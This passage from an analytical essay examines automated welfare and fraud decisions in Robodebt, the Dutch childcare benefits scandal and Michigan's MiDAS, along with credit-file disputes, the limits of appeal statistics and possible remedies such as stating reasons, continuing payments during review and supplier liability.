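| Deciding that they owed money | Mostly software, if the person gave no accepted explanation | Staff | Software alone in about 40,000 cases, with some human involvement in about 23,000 |

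### Robodebt

Before Robodebt, Australian officials manually reviewed about 20,000 cases a year in which a benefit recipient's declared income differed from tax records. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the new scheme was meant to process 866,857 such discrepancies from three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week.

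The software compared the records and asked the recipient to explain any difference online. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the annual figure, it spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt. A 10 per cent penalty could follow automatically. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and compliance officers had to direct callers to the website. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

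Estimates of Robodebt's scale differ. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports 1.763 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid a total of 751 million. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) reports 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The averaging and its weakness were not hard to understand. In an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney said departmental data showed that only 7 per cent of recipients had stable earnings from one fortnight to the next.

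There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the result of averaging is entirely predictable. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge a debt, also ruled against averaging. The department corrected those individual cases but neither appealed nor changed its method. An appeal would have made the rulings public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.

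The scheme continued until people took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated a woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and later that month the court declared a debt calculated this way invalid.

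The public has paid for most of the damage. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost at more than 2.4 billion dollars. That matches the sum of 1.751 billion in refunds and cancelled debts, a settlement of 112 million in 2021 and a second settlement of up to 548.5 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the total is therefore money the government had no lawful basis to demand.

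The second settlement provides 475 million dollars for compensation, less 35 million for the company that funded the litigation and some smaller costs. Anyone who paid any part of a debt based wholly on averaging can choose a fixed 1,750 dollars without proving a loss. People who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, with compensation capped at 50,000 dollars for a recognised psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individual assessments.

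But people had to register for compensation. About 116,000 did, so at least 317,000 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts did not. The government could have identified most of them itself, because it had already refunded those who had paid. Sending 1,750 dollars to each of the 381,000 people it had refunded would have cost about 667 million dollars, more than the fund contained, so automatic payments would have had to be smaller or the settlement larger. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

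Holding individuals to account proved harder than paying compensation. In his summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission later made thousands of documents public, and lawyers used them to claim misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that the official at least recklessly disregarded the risk of harm.

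Justice Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, said this would not have been easy to prove against the individual officials. He thought that if the claimants had proved it, holding the government liable for its employees' acts would have been "smooth sailing". No court decided the claim. The government had admitted in the earlier proceedings that it had no proper legal basis for the debts, but it did not admit liability in the settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

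Three inquiries examined the people involved. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, according to its *Executive summary*. Only the four who were still public servants received sanctions, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that this inquiry found a chain of individual failures for which no single person was accountable, which is close to Nissenbaum's problem.

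The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and released its report on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026). The *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither official to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. Investigators can sometimes get a fuller explanation in a way that makes punishment less likely.

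Morrison was the sixth person, and the anti-corruption commission made no finding of corruption against him, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. He replied that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports. That is a fair general rule, but the royal commission criticised him for not asking why he had received contradictory advice within weeks.

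### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people made the most damaging decisions about childcare benefit. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes the self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications by the risk that they were incorrect. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them the reasons for those scores.

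The model was only one route to an investigation. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies for suspected fraud and stopped payments to the families who used them. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and under the officials' very strict reading of the law, those who could not document a small part of their contribution could lose the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a mother who received 12,000 euros and could not prove a payment of 400 would owe the full 12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

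A more accurate model would therefore have spared some families an investigation, but the families it selected would still have faced the same rule. Officials also recorded many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so these parents could not repay in affordable instalments. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some families lost their homes.

In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually uncovered the rest. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee spread the responsibility among ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

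The state promised each affected parent at least 30,000 euros. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another. Better software would not solve the problems that Maarten Bouwmeester, in research cited by Carney, blames for the failure of legal safeguards in such cases: a lack of transparency, political pressure for strict welfare rules, complicated redress procedures and too little legal aid.

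### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency came closest to removing people from the decision. Its software, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants questions about any discrepancy. If a claimant did not answer within about ten days, or gave an answer it rejected, MiDAS could record the discrepancy as deliberate fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefit and a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some letters went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming years earlier.

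The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to September 2015. Robert Charette gave the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

| Who made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 accusations were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, though more than four in ten of those accusations were still wrong. Staff may not have caused the whole difference, since they may have handled different kinds of cases.

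Legal clinics, journalists and state auditors exposed the problem. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and refunded about 21 million dollars. It moved the agency's director to another post in 2017. In 2022, the state's supreme court held that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, and Michigan then agreed to pay 20 million dollars to settle the case. Claimants also sued companies that had worked on MiDAS, but the state paid that settlement.

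### When silence proves the debt

In all three cases, people had to prove that they owed nothing, and often they no longer had the records to do so. Australia's scheme went back about five years, although the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

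Whoever has the burden of proof loses when there is no evidence. In an invented example, an agency writes to 1,000 people about discrepancies in their income, and 700 of them owe nothing. If 40 per cent of the 700 reply with proof, the other 420 get a debt they do not owe. If the 300 who do owe money also get debts, 58 per cent of the 720 debts are wrong. If the agency had to obtain wage records before demanding money, the 420 would lose nothing by failing to reply.

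The 40 per cent figure is realistic. In trials of Robodebt in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of people who had gone through the online system had debts calculated by averaging.

Agencies can reasonably ask claimants questions and expect honest answers, since only the claimant may know about a cash job. But an agency that can require employers to provide wage records is better placed to prove a debt than someone who left the job five years ago. A failure to answer may justify looking further, but it is weak evidence of fraud if the letter went to an old address.

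### A mistake in a credit file

In the United States, a refused loan applicant can dispute a wrong entry in her credit file free of charge. The credit agency must usually investigate within 30 days, and it generally passes the dispute to the company that supplied the information. If the company corrects the entry or cannot verify it, the agency must change or delete it. If the company confirms its own record, the entry usually stays. She can add a short statement of her side to the file, but a scoring model may not use it.

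In the EU, the tenant can request a copy of her data and demand a correction, and the agency normally has a month to respond. While it checks the entry, she can also demand that it restrict the use of the disputed data. That protects her from a second refusal based on the same mistake, but it does not reopen the first loan application.

The best-known measure of how often disputes succeed is a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. Of these, 262 found a potentially important error and disputed it, and the agencies changed the reports of 206, or 79 per cent. The score changed for 129 people, and 52 moved to a better risk category. The success rate may be lower for people without expert help. A changed report does not always mean that the entry was false, since the supplier may have failed to verify it.

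In a 2015 follow-up, the commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had left some entries unchanged. About 70 per cent still believed that at least one entry was wrong. Some were probably mistaken, but an agency that asks the original supplier to confirm its own record may also repeat the error.

All this helps only an applicant who suspects a mistake. Someone who once paid a bill late may believe a letter that gives "late payments" as the reason, so she may not check whether the agency has recorded another person's debts. A German applicant may hear only that the bank has refused the loan. Someone who gets the loan at a higher interest rate has even less reason to look. The people in the American study found so many errors partly because researchers had asked them to check.

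### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 2,000 of them are wrong. Sixty of the people who received wrong decisions (3 per cent) appeal, and 48 win. Another 40 people appeal against correct decisions and lose.

The agency could announce that reviewers had overturned only 0.48 per cent of its decisions. A critic could reply that 48 per cent of appeals had succeeded. The true error rate is 20 per cent, and neither figure reveals it. The share of all decisions that appeals correct is

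corrected share = e × a × s

where e is the error rate, a the share of people with a wrong decision who appeal, and s the share of those who win. Here, that is 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.8. If the agency made appeals harder and a fell to 1 per cent, the corrected share would drop to 0.16 per cent without a single decision improving.

A spokeswoman for Australia's Department of Human Services said the tribunal had set aside less than 0.1 per cent of all completed reviews that had found a debt, YourLifeChoices reported. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) counted only appealed debt decisions, of which the tribunal set aside 960 of 2,699 in a year, although most of those were probably too early to be Robodebt cases. The government eventually cancelled or refunded every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The tribunal had dealt with only about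 400 of the 794,000 unlawful debts, or 0.05 per cent, according to Carney's interview with the University of Sydney.

Many people had little reason to appeal. They could not see how the software had calculated the debt, and someone who owed 300 dollars might have had to take two days off work to collect old payslips. The department also left 220 tribunal rulings against averaging unchallenged and unpublished, so those cases drew less attention. For similar reasons, the number of review requests about Australian home care is a poor guide to the algorithm's errors.

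To estimate its error rate, an agency has to examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. If experts reassessed 400 of the 10,000 decisions in the example, they would expect to find about 80 errors, which would put the true rate roughly between 16 and 24 per cent.

### What would put mistakes right

Giving reasons with every decision is the cheapest remedy. The Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt. Someone who had worked for only half the year could have spotted the mistake in a letter that said, "We assumed you earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight." A lender that refuses credit could list the entries that lowered the score most, so that the applicant could recognise a debt that is not hers. But reasons do not help people who never receive the letter, and they help little if nobody can change the result.

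Continuing payments during a review protects people from the worst consequences of a mistake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an official stops certain welfare payments. The cost depends on how many people turn out not to be entitled. Suppose a review takes twelve weeks, during which the agency pays 4,200 dollars. If it later recovers 60 per cent from someone who was not entitled, it loses 1,680. If it stops payments to someone who was entitled, back pay will not undo an eviction, and suppose the harm is equivalent to 5,000. It should then continue paying if the chance that the person is entitled is above

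1,680 / (1,680 + 5,000) = 25 per cent

A fraud flag would have to be right more than three times out of four to justify stopping the payment at once. If the agency is demanding repayment of past benefits, it could suspend collection until the review ends. It would lose little by waiting, unless the person was likely to disappear or hide the money.

Neither remedy helps people who do not complain. Since software repeats the same error in every similar case, a successful challenge should make the agency search for the other cases. After the first tribunal ruling against averaging, a rule could have required the department either to appeal publicly within a set time or to stop using the method and recalculate the affected debts. This would have protected far more people than 220 separate rulings did. Carney concludes that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to resolve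 individual grievances but neglected measures against systemic harm.

Correcting every case can mean cancelling debts that people really owed. Some of the Australians whose debts the government cancelled had probably been overpaid, but checking each case properly would have cost money and taken years. People can also disagree about which cases are similar. The Robodebt settlements exclude people who received a notice but whose debts officials then calculated from actual payslips. Five people objected to that exclusion in 2026, one of them on the grounds that those excluded had also suffered "pain and anguish". Justice Beach considered the exclusion fair because the government had not raised unlawful debts against the people excluded.

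Supplier liability is most useful for faults that only the supplier could have found, such as the wrong version of the algorithm in Arkansas. The agency that bought that software had no easy way to discover that it ignored diabetes. Making the supplier pay for such faults would give it a reason to test the software before delivery. Liability would have done little about Robodebt, because the government itself chose to rely on averaging.

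The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make its maker liable without proof of negligence. It covers harm such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not purely financial losses, so a person who lost only money, for example through a refused loan, would have to rely on other law.

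It would be unfair to make a claimant work out whether the agency or its supplier caused the mistake, since both may keep the evidence secret. The agency could compensate her first and then recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. The same arrangement would suit lending. A bank that refused the tenant because of another customer's phone bill could reconsider her application as soon as the credit agency corrected the entry. The bank, the credit agency and the phone company could argue afterwards about who should pay for the delay.
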